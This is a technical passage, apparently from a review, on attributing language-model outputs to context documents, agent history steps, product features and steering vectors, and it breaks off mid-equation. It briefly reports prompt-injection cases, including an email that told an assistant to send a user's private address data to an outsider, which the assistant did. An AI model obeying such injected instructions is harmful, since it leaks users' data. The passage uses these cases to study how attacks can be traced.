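In an independent comparison, Nematov and colleagues took 100 queries from each of two question sets, with ten documents per query, and found by exhaustive search which documents did the most damage when removed together. The table shows what share of the two most damaging documents each method identified on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

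| Method | Runs with documents removed | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | All subsets | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Leave-one-out does worst, as expected when half of the documents for each query can help answer it. The linear fit takes less compute than the exact calculation and performs almost as well. Refining attribution to single tokens adds little. *TokenShapley* (2025) scored 0.417 on a combined measure of precision and recall for the top five sentences, against 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 random samples.

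Finding a single dominant element is easier than dividing credit among several. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack a model's answer. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite scored the hidden instructions higher than anything else in the context. It did the same in 90% and 85% of cases in two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini.

### Attention and gradients as cheaper substitutes

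ContextCite takes at least 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, so researchers have looked for scores in what the model computes anyway. Language models contain *attention heads*, components that give each earlier token a weight, which sets how much information they take from it when processing the current token. Averaging these attention weights over all heads gives a score for every token with almost no extra computation. A *gradient* measures how fast the log-probability of the answer would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens. The usual gradient score adds up absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

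Attention has a poor record as an explanation of a model's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that average attention nearly matched ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. It also cites earlier findings that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and can often be changed without much effect on the output.

Their own method, AT2, rests on the observation that heads do different jobs. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended to the three field-goal distances, while others attended to apparently unrelated words. AT2 therefore learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$ and scores a source $s$ as

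$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\,\text{Attn}_h(s),$$

where $\text{Attn}_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of the context in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and looks for coefficients whose scores predict the effects. That takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

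AT2 performed about as well as linear fits that need many removals for every example, and consistently better than averaged attention or gradients. It worked nearly as well when its training examples came from a general collection instead of the task at hand. But its training rewards correlation, which doesn't depend on units, so AT2's scores can rank documents but can't measure how many nats each contributed. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models.

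### Repeated facts in real documents

The duplicate problem is common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked questions about long reports, financial filings and papers, where a sentence often restates a number from a chart. In about a fifth of the test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passage that the benchmark listed as its source.

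They then covered passages with grey boxes and asked the questions again. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads page images, had correctly answered 29 questions whose key fact appeared more than once. It still answered 25 of them correctly when the listed passage was covered, but 9 when every known copy was covered. For 16 of the 29 answers, a leave-one-out test would have counted the passage as unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact in it. This share was between 41% and 56% in all four models tested.

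As in the two-page example, ContextCite divided credit among the copies of a fact. The listed passage received about a third of the score it would get as the only source, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about as much as a single source normally does. An auditor could therefore remove or score the copies as a group, once someone has found them. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies, and covering the ones it found had 78% of the effect of covering all the known copies. Covering copies cannot show which one the model used for its answer, because the answer would be the same whichever one it read.

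### Agents and their actions

An agent's context grows step by step as it calls tools and reads the results. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay this history one step at a time and record how much each step raises the log-probability of the action the agent finally took. In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project, and the email contained an instruction to send private address data to an outsider. The assistant obeyed, and the step in which the email arrived produced the largest gain in log-probability.

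Like Shapley values, these gains add up to the total change over the replay, but they come from a single order of arrival. In the hotel example, the page that the agent happened to read first would get all 1.386 nats and the other page would get none. This is reasonable for finding when the agent's decision changed, but it makes the second page look harmless.

Within an important step, Qian and colleagues score each sentence by adding two quantities. *Drop* is the log-probability lost when the sentence is missing, and *hold* is the log-probability with the sentence alone minus that with the full context. The full context cancels out of the sum:

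$$\text{drop}(s)+\text{hold}(s) = \log p(\text{action}\mid s) - \log p(\text{action}\mid \text{everything except } s).$$

Drop and hold are both 0 for the hotel pages. For two documents that are useless apart, drop is 1.386 and hold is −1.386, so the sum is again 0. Reporting drop and hold separately would distinguish the two cases. In tests on eight constructed histories, 94% of the method's top-ranked sentences were ones that all five human annotators had marked, against 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. That difference is small given so few histories, and the annotators judged what probably influenced the agent rather than measuring it.

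An action can also involve several decisions. If an airline's agent cancels a booking, a policy may explain why it cancelled, while the user's message explains which booking it chose. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor ask about one decision at a time. The method turns the question into a choice between the real action and an alternative without the feature being asked about, such as proceeding without committing to that booking number. It presents the two to a small open model as options A and B, in both orders, and calculates how sensitive the log-odds between them are to each part of the history. It then gives more weight to parts whose words are related to the auditor's question.

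Using the 2-billion-parameter model Granite 3.3, this method ranked the correct source first for 57% of questions, compared with 38% for ContextCite and 32% for leave-one-out. It took 2.8 seconds per question, while ContextCite took 16. With Qwen3.5-2B, it ranked the correct source first less often than both (38%, against 42% and 45%), but more often had it among the top five. Human-checked annotations of the visible history define the correct sources. The method also uses the small model as a proxy for the agent that acted, so a high score is evidence of a documented link, not of a causal effect on that agent.

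### One fixed response

Most attribution methods explain why the model produced one exact piece of text, a weakness that contrasting two actions avoids. Suppose an assistant writes "I'd go for the cheaper hotel", and removing an instruction to sound friendly lowers the probability of this sentence from 10% to 1%. The instruction gets a score of 2.4 nats even if the assistant would have recommended the cheaper hotel just as often without it.

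Nematov and colleagues found that when two documents gave the same fact in different words, the one that came first always scored higher. Wording probably explains this. In their published example, the model's answer borrowed the wording of whichever document came first, and a document makes the model more likely to use its phrases.

Longer statements also produce larger scores, because each additional word is another chance for the text to differ. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a sentence in a news article scored 34.3 nats for its effect on one sentence of a summary. This means that the model would have been extremely unlikely to write that exact summary sentence without the source. The same score for a decision would mean that the odds had been multiplied by about 800 trillion. For decisions between fixed options, replacing the probability of the text with the log-odds between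 the options makes the scores comparable with the shifts in earlier sections.

### What removal does to the text

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. ContextCite removes about half the sentences at a time, so it often measures the model's response to passages that nobody would write. AT2 leaves the text in place and blocks the model's attention to the chosen parts, but the model then processes text with gaps that it would not normally encounter.

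Removal can also miss an influence that passes through the model's own words. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place when a document is removed. The document that supplied the birth year may then get no credit for the age. A document can also score zero for a statement it fully supports if the model had already learned the fact in training. Attribution scores measure what caused a statement, so they can't replace citations, which readers use to check it.

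### A steering vector as one more element

The Shapley formula can be applied to elements other than text, because it uses only the decision under each combination of inputs. A steering vector at a fixed strength can be one of those inputs, since it is either on or off, just as a document is either present or absent. A linear fit could include the vector as one more column of zeros and ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that earlier work had already fitted equations of this kind to the effects of removing internal parts of a model. Switching off a vector is also cleaner than deleting a sentence, because the text stays the same.

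The corrigibility test on Llama 2 by Panickssery and colleagues amounts to a small experiment of this type, since it measured all four combinations of a system prompt and a vector. The combined shift is nearly the sum of the two separate shifts, so the three scoring methods almost agree. The prompt scores 1.04 nats when added alone, 1.00 when removed from the pair, and 1.02 by Shapley value. The corresponding scores for the vector are 1.30, 1.26 and 1.28. They apply only to the vector at strength 1, and at strength 2 it would count as a different element.

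## Choice models: several inputs in one equation and their exchange rates

Attribution treats an element as either present or absent, but many inputs vary in amount. A hotel can cost slightly more than its rival or twice as much, and its rating can be 4.2 or 4.7. Economists use *choice models* to estimate a weight for each attribute, which is how much one unit of it adds to an option's appeal. When several attributes are in one equation, the ratio of two weights gives their exchange rate, such as how large a discount has the same effect as an endorsement.

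### Utilities and choice probabilities

The standard choice model is the *conditional logit*. It gives each option $j$ a *utility*, which is a weighted sum of the option's attributes plus a random term:

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad V_j = \beta_1 x_{j1} + \beta_2 x_{j2} + \dots$$

The chooser takes the option with the highest utility. As *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) recounts, if the random terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probabilities take a form that goes back to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974:

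$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

This is the softmax function again, with utilities in place of token scores. One more unit of an attribute with weight $\beta$ therefore shifts the log-odds of its option by $\beta$ nats. The shift is the same against any one other option and against all the others combined, because only one option's utility has changed. The two ways of measuring the cheap hotel's shift, which earlier gave opposite signs, would give the same result here.

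That agreement depends on the strong assumption that when one product gains share, the other products lose it in proportion to their own shares. If a badge raises a product from 10% to 24%, most of those 14 points might in practice come from a near-copy of the product.

Anything that adds the same amount to every option's utility cancels out of the formula. A system prompt is the same for all the products on a page, so it can affect the choice only by changing the weights on their attributes.

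### Eight products on a randomised page

Real sales data are a poor source for these weights, because good products tend to have high ratings, endorsements and prominent positions all at once. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising all the features at the same time. They built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, and had three models from 2025 each choose one product per page, on 500 pages per product category. For every page they shuffled the positions, multiplied each price by a random factor, altered the ratings and the numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a notice that only a few items remain.

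The experiment assigns the endorsement to a product at random, so the endorsement's weight is a causal effect. The equation also includes a constant for each product, which accounts for the appeal of its brand, title and picture. A single experiment therefore measures the effects of position, labels, price, rating and reviews, all in nats. No listing carries more than one label, so the experiment can't show whether the labels' effects add.

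The table gives each shift in nats, followed by the price change that would offset it.

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 1.06 (+92%) | 0.80 (+65%) | 1.90 (+138%) |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 (+113%) | 1.05 (+91%) | 0.34 (+17%) |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 0.49 (+35%) | 0.83 (+67%) | 0.54 (+28%) |
| Twice as many reviews | 0.29 (+19%) | 0.51 (+37%) | 0.35 (+17%) |
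| "Sponsored" label | −0.14 (−8%) | −0.25 (−14%) | −0.26 (−11%) |

All three models are more likely to choose products with endorsements, high ratings and many reviews, and less likely to choose sponsored ones, but they differ in how much each attribute matters. For Gemini, the effect of an endorsement, in nats, is more than five times that of the top row, while Claude and GPT-4.1 react more strongly to the row. GPT-4.1 also favours the first column, Claude the second and third, and Gemini the third and fourth, so a seller could not buy one position that is best for all three.

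### The price equivalent

The *price equivalent* of an attribute is the price increase that would exactly cancel its effect. The equation uses the logarithm of price, so multiplying the price by $\lambda$ changes utility by $\beta_{\text{price}}\ln\lambda$. Setting the total change to zero gives

$$\beta_{\text{tag}} + \beta_{\text{price}}\ln\lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda - 1 = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta_{\text{tag}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}\right) - 1.$$

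For Claude Sonnet 4, the endorsement has a weight of 1.060 and log price a weight of −1.623. The ratio of their sizes is 0.653, and $e^{0.653}$ is 1.92, so a seller with the endorsement could charge 92% more and keep the same chance of a sale. The endorsement alone would raise a product's chance of a sale from 10% to 24.3%, and the higher price would bring it back to 10%.

The sampling error is considerable, with a 95% interval of roughly +72% to +115% if the errors in the two weights are treated as independent. The estimate also depends mostly on the assumption that the effect of log price stays linear for large price increases, because listings rarely had such increases. The random price factors had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, so only about one listing in 70 had its price raised by 92% or more, and about one in 500 by at least the 138% quoted for Gemini.

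Exchange rates can also change between versions of a model. Besbes and colleagues began with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google replaced while they were writing. The weight on the top row went from −0.071, which lowered a product's odds of being chosen by 7%, to +0.586, which raised them by 80%. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the products on sale were the same.

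A model's weights may change even if its name stays the same. When the researchers repeated the main experiment in September 2025, less than two months after the first run, Claude and GPT-4.1 gave similar results, but Gemini's top-row weight had risen from 0.344 to 0.659. Its price equivalent for the top row rose from 17% to 40%.

Besbes and colleagues have since extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Endorsements, lower prices, better ratings and more reviews still make a product more likely to be chosen, sponsored labels still make it less likely, and position effects still differ from model to model. Matching directions are a weak form of replication, because the sizes of the effects can still differ widely. Every effect in the table had the same direction in all three older models, but their price equivalents for the top row ranged from 17% to 113%.

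### When the price weight changes

The weights depend closely on the pages used to estimate them. Besbes and colleagues also gave the models pages on which one listing was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones. With a price weight of −1.623, the conditional logit predicts that a 1% discount raises a product's share from 12.5% to 12.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose the discounted listing 99.5% of the time.

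On the main pages, where brands and ratings differ, a 1% discount is one small consideration among many, while on a page of identical products it is the only thing that can decide the choice. Price equivalents would still hold if all the weights had grown by the same factor, because a common factor cancels in a ratio, but it is an open question whether the weights do grow together.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that they don't. They measured price equivalents directly, without assuming an equation. A model saw two products with the same specifications, price and ratings, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. The researchers then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. They balanced which product got the sentence and which came first. These are the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

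| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit has a printed serial number | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few are left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

The first column would rank the serial number level with the best-seller claim and the last sentence as weakest. Measured by price, the last sentence is the strongest, even though both products' sentences state the same fact. Equal-price rates near 100% can't rise much further, so they hide differences in strength, and log-odds don't help when a model makes the same choice 144 times out of 144. Adding an opposing price difference brings the choice rate back to a range where differences are measurable.

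But the price equivalent is still a ratio, and its denominator, the price weight, varied greatly. Each percentage point of extra price counted against a product by about 1.1 nats with no added sentence, 0.3 with the best-seller claim, and 0.1 with the "9 in 10" sentence. The best-seller claim's own effect is therefore about 12.9 × 0.3, or 3.9 nats. Dividing this by the price weight from the test without a sentence would give a price equivalent of 3.5% instead of 12.9%.

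The equation of Besbes and colleagues uses the same price weight for listings with and without an endorsement. If an endorsement also makes models less sensitive to a product's price, the real price equivalents of endorsements are higher than the table shows.

This also helps explain why the two studies' figures are so far apart. An expert recommendation was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o, while the shop's endorsement was worth 65% to GPT-4.1. The studies tested different cues and models, but they also gave the models different products to choose between. When two products are otherwise identical, a small price difference decides the choice, so a cue can offset only a small price difference.

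Comparing models by their price equivalents is riskier still. At equal prices, every model that engaged with the task chose the expert-recommended product between 75% and 100% of the time. Yet the recommendation's price equivalent for Claude Sonnet was only 1.6%, because that model almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products when it cost 10% more. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, did so 44% of the time. It also chose the best-seller even at more than double the price, so its very large price equivalent mostly reflects insensitivity to price.

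The same study offers some support for adding the effects of separate inputs together. Buecheler and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three sentences (popularity, a store associate's recommendation and low stock), replacing each absent sentence with a neutral one. They detected no interaction between the sentences on either the log-odds or the price scale. The test used only six pairs of products, so it could have missed moderate interactions.

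### Ratings, prices and nudges in one design

Price equivalents are meaningful only if a model trades one attribute against another. A model might instead compare ratings first and use price only to break ties. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models for such rules. The models browsed an online shop with two product pages open and put one product in the cart. The researchers added a *nudge*, a small cue that steers a choice without restricting it, to one page, the other or neither. They used ten different nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!", and ran more than 80,000 trials.

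They then repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too. Effects are in percentage points:

| Model | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
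| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

For GPT-5, the same nudges had four times the effect when the products had equal ratings and prices. Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which ratings come first, then price, then everything else. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this hierarchy less well, since equal ratings did not increase the effect of price on its choices.

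Part of the pattern may come from measuring in percentage points. If a nudge always adds 2 nats to the log-odds of the product it favours, it raises that product's chance of being chosen from 50% to 88% when the two products are evenly matched, a gain of 38 points. If ratings already give one product a 95% chance, the same nudge adds 4 points when it favours that product and 23 when it favours the other, or about 14 on average. The nudge would therefore look nearly three times as strong after matching, even though its effect in log-odds is constant. Percentage points alone can't distinguish this from a real hierarchy.

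The models' weak response to the size of a difference is better evidence that they follow simple rules. In a follow-up with a wider range of gaps, they were only modestly more likely to choose the cheaper product even when the other cost twice as much, and a rating advantage of a full point rarely had a significant effect. They seemed to react mainly to *which* product was cheaper or better rated. If so, there is no stable answer to how large a discount would offset a nudge, because a 5% discount might have the same effect as a 50% one. Not every choice follows this pattern, since GPT-4o chose the best-selling headphones less and less often as their price rose.

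Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same products. They chose the nudged product 9.9 points more often, while the effects of ratings, prices and order were all under 10 points and not statistically significant. Ratings affected most models much more than they affected people, but nudges affected Llama 4 Maverick and several other models less.

### When the user states a preference

The user had expressed no preference in those trials. Cherep and colleagues then told six of the models something about the user, such as that they were on a tight budget or distrusted experts. When the user distrusted experts, expert endorsements lost nearly all of their effect and occasionally backfired. When the user valued expert opinion, the models followed the endorsement almost every time and largely stopped responding to ratings and prices. The same happened with the other preferences, so one sentence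 about the user could suppress most of the influences measured in the main experiment.

The shopping pages of Besbes and colleagues show this in the weights. Their prompt in one condition told the model to ignore position, and in another it did the same and added that the user was price sensitive. Comparing these two conditions isolates the added sentence. For Claude Sonnet 4 it had the following effects:

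| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of log price | −1.762 | −5.644 |
| Weight of "Overall Pick" | 0.686 | −0.010 |
| Weight of the top row | 1.039 | 0.602 |
| Price equivalent of the top row | +80% | +11% |

The top row lost less than half of its weight in nats but most of its value in money. This happened because the weight on price had grown, and a price equivalent is an input's weight divided by the weight on price.

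The size of an instruction like this in nats depends on the options being compared. Through the price weight alone, it shifts the choice between two products by 0.37 nats if one costs 10% more than the other, by 2.69 nats if one costs twice as much, and by zero if their prices are equal. By contrast, telling Claude to ignore position lowered the top row's weight only from 1.25 to 1.04, so a direct instruction about an attribute does not always have much effect on its weight.

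### The user, the document and the model's own knowledge

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) put a model's own knowledge, a user's claim and a document's claim in one equation. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. Before the question, the model saw a claim from the user, a claim from a document, both or neither. The claims could be right or wrong. A typical pair is "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is bank, documents say".

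This study uses ordinary logistic regression, which predicts whether the answer is right instead of comparing the utilities of options:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P P + U(\delta_U + \beta_U C_U) + D(\delta_D + \beta_D C_D).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and $P$ is 1 if the model answers correctly when it sees no claims. $U$ is 1 if the user makes a claim, and $C_U$ is 1 if that claim is correct. $D$ and $C_D$ are defined the same way for the document.

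The study reports each effect as an *odds ratio*, the factor by which it multiplies the odds. A correct claim from the user has an odds ratio of $e^{\delta_U+\beta_U}$. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, this was 7.88 (2.06 nats), enough to raise the probability of a right answer from 50% to 89%. The odds ratio for a correct claim from a document was 10.53 (2.35 nats).

Documents outweighed users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, usually by a small margin. The user's odds ratio divided by the document's averaged 0.895, a difference of about 0.11 nats. The extremes were 0.43, for a small Qwen model that reasons before answering, and 1.55, for a Llama model without instruction training. In both the Llama and Qwen families, instruction training increased the preference for documents.

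The wording may account for some of the difference. In the common-sense questions, users "think", "suppose" or "reckon", while documents "state" or "indicate", so the document often sounds more certain. When the researchers put the claims in fuller sentences about the question, the average ratio rose to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on mathematics, and the preference almost disappeared.

### Shares of summed odds ratios

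To show how much a model relies on each source, Li and colleagues divide that source's odds ratio by the sum of all three. GPT-4o's own knowledge had an odds ratio of 69.95 on the common-sense questions, so its share is

$$\frac{69.95}{69.95 + 7.88 + 10.53} = 79\%.$$

This number is hard to defend because odds ratios combine by multiplication, so a source with no effect has an odds ratio of 1, not 0. If two sources have no effect and the third multiplies the odds by 8, the first two still get 10% each.

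Shares also depend on how the analyst groups the sources. Suppose that a model's own knowledge multiplies the odds by 16 and each of two documents multiplies them by 4. If the analyst counts the documents separately, the share of the model's own knowledge is 16/(16 + 4 + 4), or 67%. If the analyst counts them as one source, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16, and the share of the model's own knowledge falls to 16/(16 + 16), or 50%.

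The shares also change with how consistently the model answers, even when the balance between the sources stays the same. Odds ratios of 4, 2 and 2 give the first source a share of 50%. If the model becomes less random and all its weights double, the ratios become 16, 4 and 4, and the first source's share rises to 67%.

Logarithms fix all three faults. In nats, the effects of the sources add up to the whole shift between a question the model gets wrong without help and one it gets right with both claims agreeing with it. The table gives the shares for the model's own knowledge, recalculated from the published odds ratios. The results are approximate because those ratios are averages over four regressions.

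| Model and questions | Odds ratios (own, user, document) | Published share of own knowledge | Share in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, common sense | 69.95, 7.88, 10.53 | 79% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini, common sense | 33.82, 12.13, 18.36 | 53% | 39% |
| Llama3-8B, mathematics | 8.17, 59.78, 49.86 | 7% | 21% |

GPT-4o still relies more on its own knowledge than GPT-4o-mini does, but the gap shrinks from 27 points to 10. Even shares in nats are not meaningful if a source has a negative effect, so it is safest to report the three shifts themselves. Dividing the user's odds ratio by the document's avoids these problems because the result is the difference between two shifts, converted back from nats.

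Both versions also favour own knowledge over the other two inputs. Its odds ratio compares questions the model gets right by itself with questions it gets wrong, while the other two compare a correct claim with no claim. The matching figure for the user, $e^{\beta_U}$, would compare a correct claim with a wrong one, and it would be larger whenever wrong claims do harm. The researchers also couldn't randomise own knowledge, so its weight includes whatever else makes some questions easier than others.

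### Selective and impressionable models

A large weight on outside claims is useful if the claims are true. Li and colleagues therefore use questions with a single claim to calculate how often a model keeps its right answer when the claim is wrong, and how often it gives up a wrong answer when the claim is right. They call a model *selective* if both rates are at least 50%, and *impressionable* if it accepts corrections but fails to keep its right answers. From 67% to 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the source and the question set. On average, models accepted 78% to 90% of corrections but resisted only 31% to 41% of false claims.

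The test is demanding because each false claim names the wrong answer that the model already rated most likely. A model can also count as selective without judging the claims, if it is more confident when it is right. For example, a model that typically favours its right answers by 3 nats and its wrong ones by 1 will keep the right answers and abandon the wrong ones if every claim pushes it 2 nats towards the answer named.

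Training can change these rates. After training on questions with every combination of true and false claims, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its right answers when a claim was wrong, up from 18%, and accepted 65% of corrections, down from 92%. This makes it selective by the definition above, although part of the improvement is resistance to claims of any kind. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 52% when all the claims were false and fell from 97% to 90% when they were all true.

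## Steering vectors and prompts in one equation

The experimenter sets the strength of a steering vector as a number, so it can enter a regression just as a price can. Bigelow and colleagues put this strength and the number of examples in the prompt into one equation for log-odds, which lets them calculate how many examples have the same effect as a vector. The calculation assumes that every unit of strength adds the same number of nats to the log-odds. Experiments that vary only the strength show how far this holds.

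### Steerability as a slope

When a question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest, the log-odds between them is the model's score for that answer minus its score for the other. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) defines *steerability* as the slope of the straight line that best fits the average log-odds at several steering strengths. If the average is −1.0 nats at strength −1, 0.4 without steering and 1.8 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.4 nats per unit of strength. Like strength itself, the slope depends on how the researchers scaled the steering vector.

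Bhattarai and Alhanai measured slopes for 38 sets of questions about personas, truthfulness and safety, in six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to predict the slope from the activations used to build the vector. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the vector divided by the spread of the activations within the two groups of examples. Length may explain some of this correlation, since a longer vector raises the ratio and also makes each unit of strength change the activations more. But the average agreement in direction between the vector and the individual pairs of examples doesn't depend on length, and it predicted the slope nearly as well. A vector seems to work best when all the pairs differ in the same direction.

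*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.05 with steering success. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the noise, and they measured success by a judge model's ratings of free text, not by a slope in log-odds.

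A steering vector can have a good average slope and still fail on many questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions and looked at each question separately. For about a third of the questions, the vector moved the log-odds away from the behaviour it was supposed to promote. The share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. The average shift can be positive even when a third of the shifts are in the wrong direction, as happens if they follow a bell curve with a mean of +0.43 nats and a standard deviation of 1 nat.

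Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples or the answer filled in. All seven gave a positive average effect and none was clearly the best, although vectors for the same behaviour could point in almost unrelated directions. The set of questions mattered much more than how the prompts were written. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours.

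Even a steep and reliable slope doesn't prove that the vector's concept caused the shift. In *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection*, vectors for themes irrelevant to policy flipped a model's policy decisions at least as often as vectors for ethically relevant concepts. Interpreting a slope therefore also requires a placebo, such as the slope for a vector of an irrelevant theme.

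### Where the straight line ends

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what strength should do in a simplified language model, where the vector acts just before the model calculates its token scores. Each unit of strength then adds a fixed amount $g_i$ to the score of token $i$. Since log-odds between two tokens depend only on their own scores, they follow a straight line:

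$$\ln\frac{p_i(m)}{p_k(m)} = \ln\frac{p_i(0)}{p_k(0)} + m\,(g_i - g_k).$$

The probability of a single token can still rise and then fall. Suppose a vector for joy adds 2 nats per unit to "joyful", 1 to "good" and 0 to "fine". The results below use invented starting probabilities.

| Strength | "joyful" | "good" | "fine" | Log-odds, "good" over "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% | −1.44 |
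| 1 | 5% | 37% | 58% | −0.44 |
| 2 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 1.56 |
| 4 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 2.56 |

The log-odds of "good" over "fine" rise by exactly 1 nat at every step, but the probability of "good" peaks near strength 2 because "joyful" then overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens have such a peak, while the average probability of the target concept's tokens keeps rising. An experimenter who tracked only the probability of "good" could wrongly conclude that the vector had stopped working.

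They also derive the cost to the model's general ability, measured by cross-entropy, the average surprise of the model at ordinary text. For small strengths the increase is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{m^2}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(g)},$$

where the last factor is the variance of $g$ over the next tokens the model expects, averaged over contexts. The cost grows with the square of the strength, as KL divergence does.

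Real models also rescale their activations between layers. At very large strengths the vector dominates the activations, and the theory predicts that the output no longer depends on the prompt. Tests on eleven models mostly agreed with the theory. The share of responses showing a concept usually followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased, except in some cases where the output became mostly punctuation. Cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength and leveled off at large strengths.

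Bigelow and colleagues' data show a similar breakdown. They tested whether models answer Yes or No as a certain persona would. The effect of steering on Llama-3.1-8B fitted a straight line in log-odds for strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic personas, and from −3 to 3 for three others. At much larger strengths, the share of answers matching the persona returned to 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. This is what one would expect if the model's answers no longer depended on the prompt. Half the statements call for Yes and half for No, so a model that gives both kinds the same probability of Yes matches the persona 50% of the time, whatever that probability is.

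In free text, the useful range of steering strengths depends on which other qualities of the text the experimenter wants to preserve. Bas and Novak found that as strength increased, ratings of the target trait rose and then fell, while the text's coherence fell throughout. For a persona that promotes veganism, vectors built from more examples remained usable at higher strengths.

### Adding examples to the equation

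Bigelow and colleagues asked each model whether a given statement was something it would say. Before the question, the prompt contained $N$ earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered such questions in character, for instance as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Most of the personas were ones that models rarely adopt unprompted. The equation for the model's answer rests on five assumptions:

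1. *Two hypotheses.* The model either takes on the persona or doesn't, and the probability of a matching answer equals its belief in the persona.
2. *Bayes' rule.* The log-odds of the persona are the starting log-odds plus the weight of the evidence in the examples.
3. *Equal penalties.* Each example that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All the examples match the persona, so they count only against the alternative, and the evidence grows in proportion to $N$.
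4. *Diminishing returns.* Earlier experiments found that later examples teach a model less. If example number $n$ adds about $A\,n^{-\alpha}$ nats, then $N$ examples add about $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\gamma = A/(1-\alpha)$. This replaces the straight proportion in the third assumption.
5. *A linear readout.* The log-odds of the persona are a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's activations. Adding the vector at strength $m$ changes that sum by $a\,m$, whatever the prompt.

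With $b$ for the starting log-odds, the whole equation is

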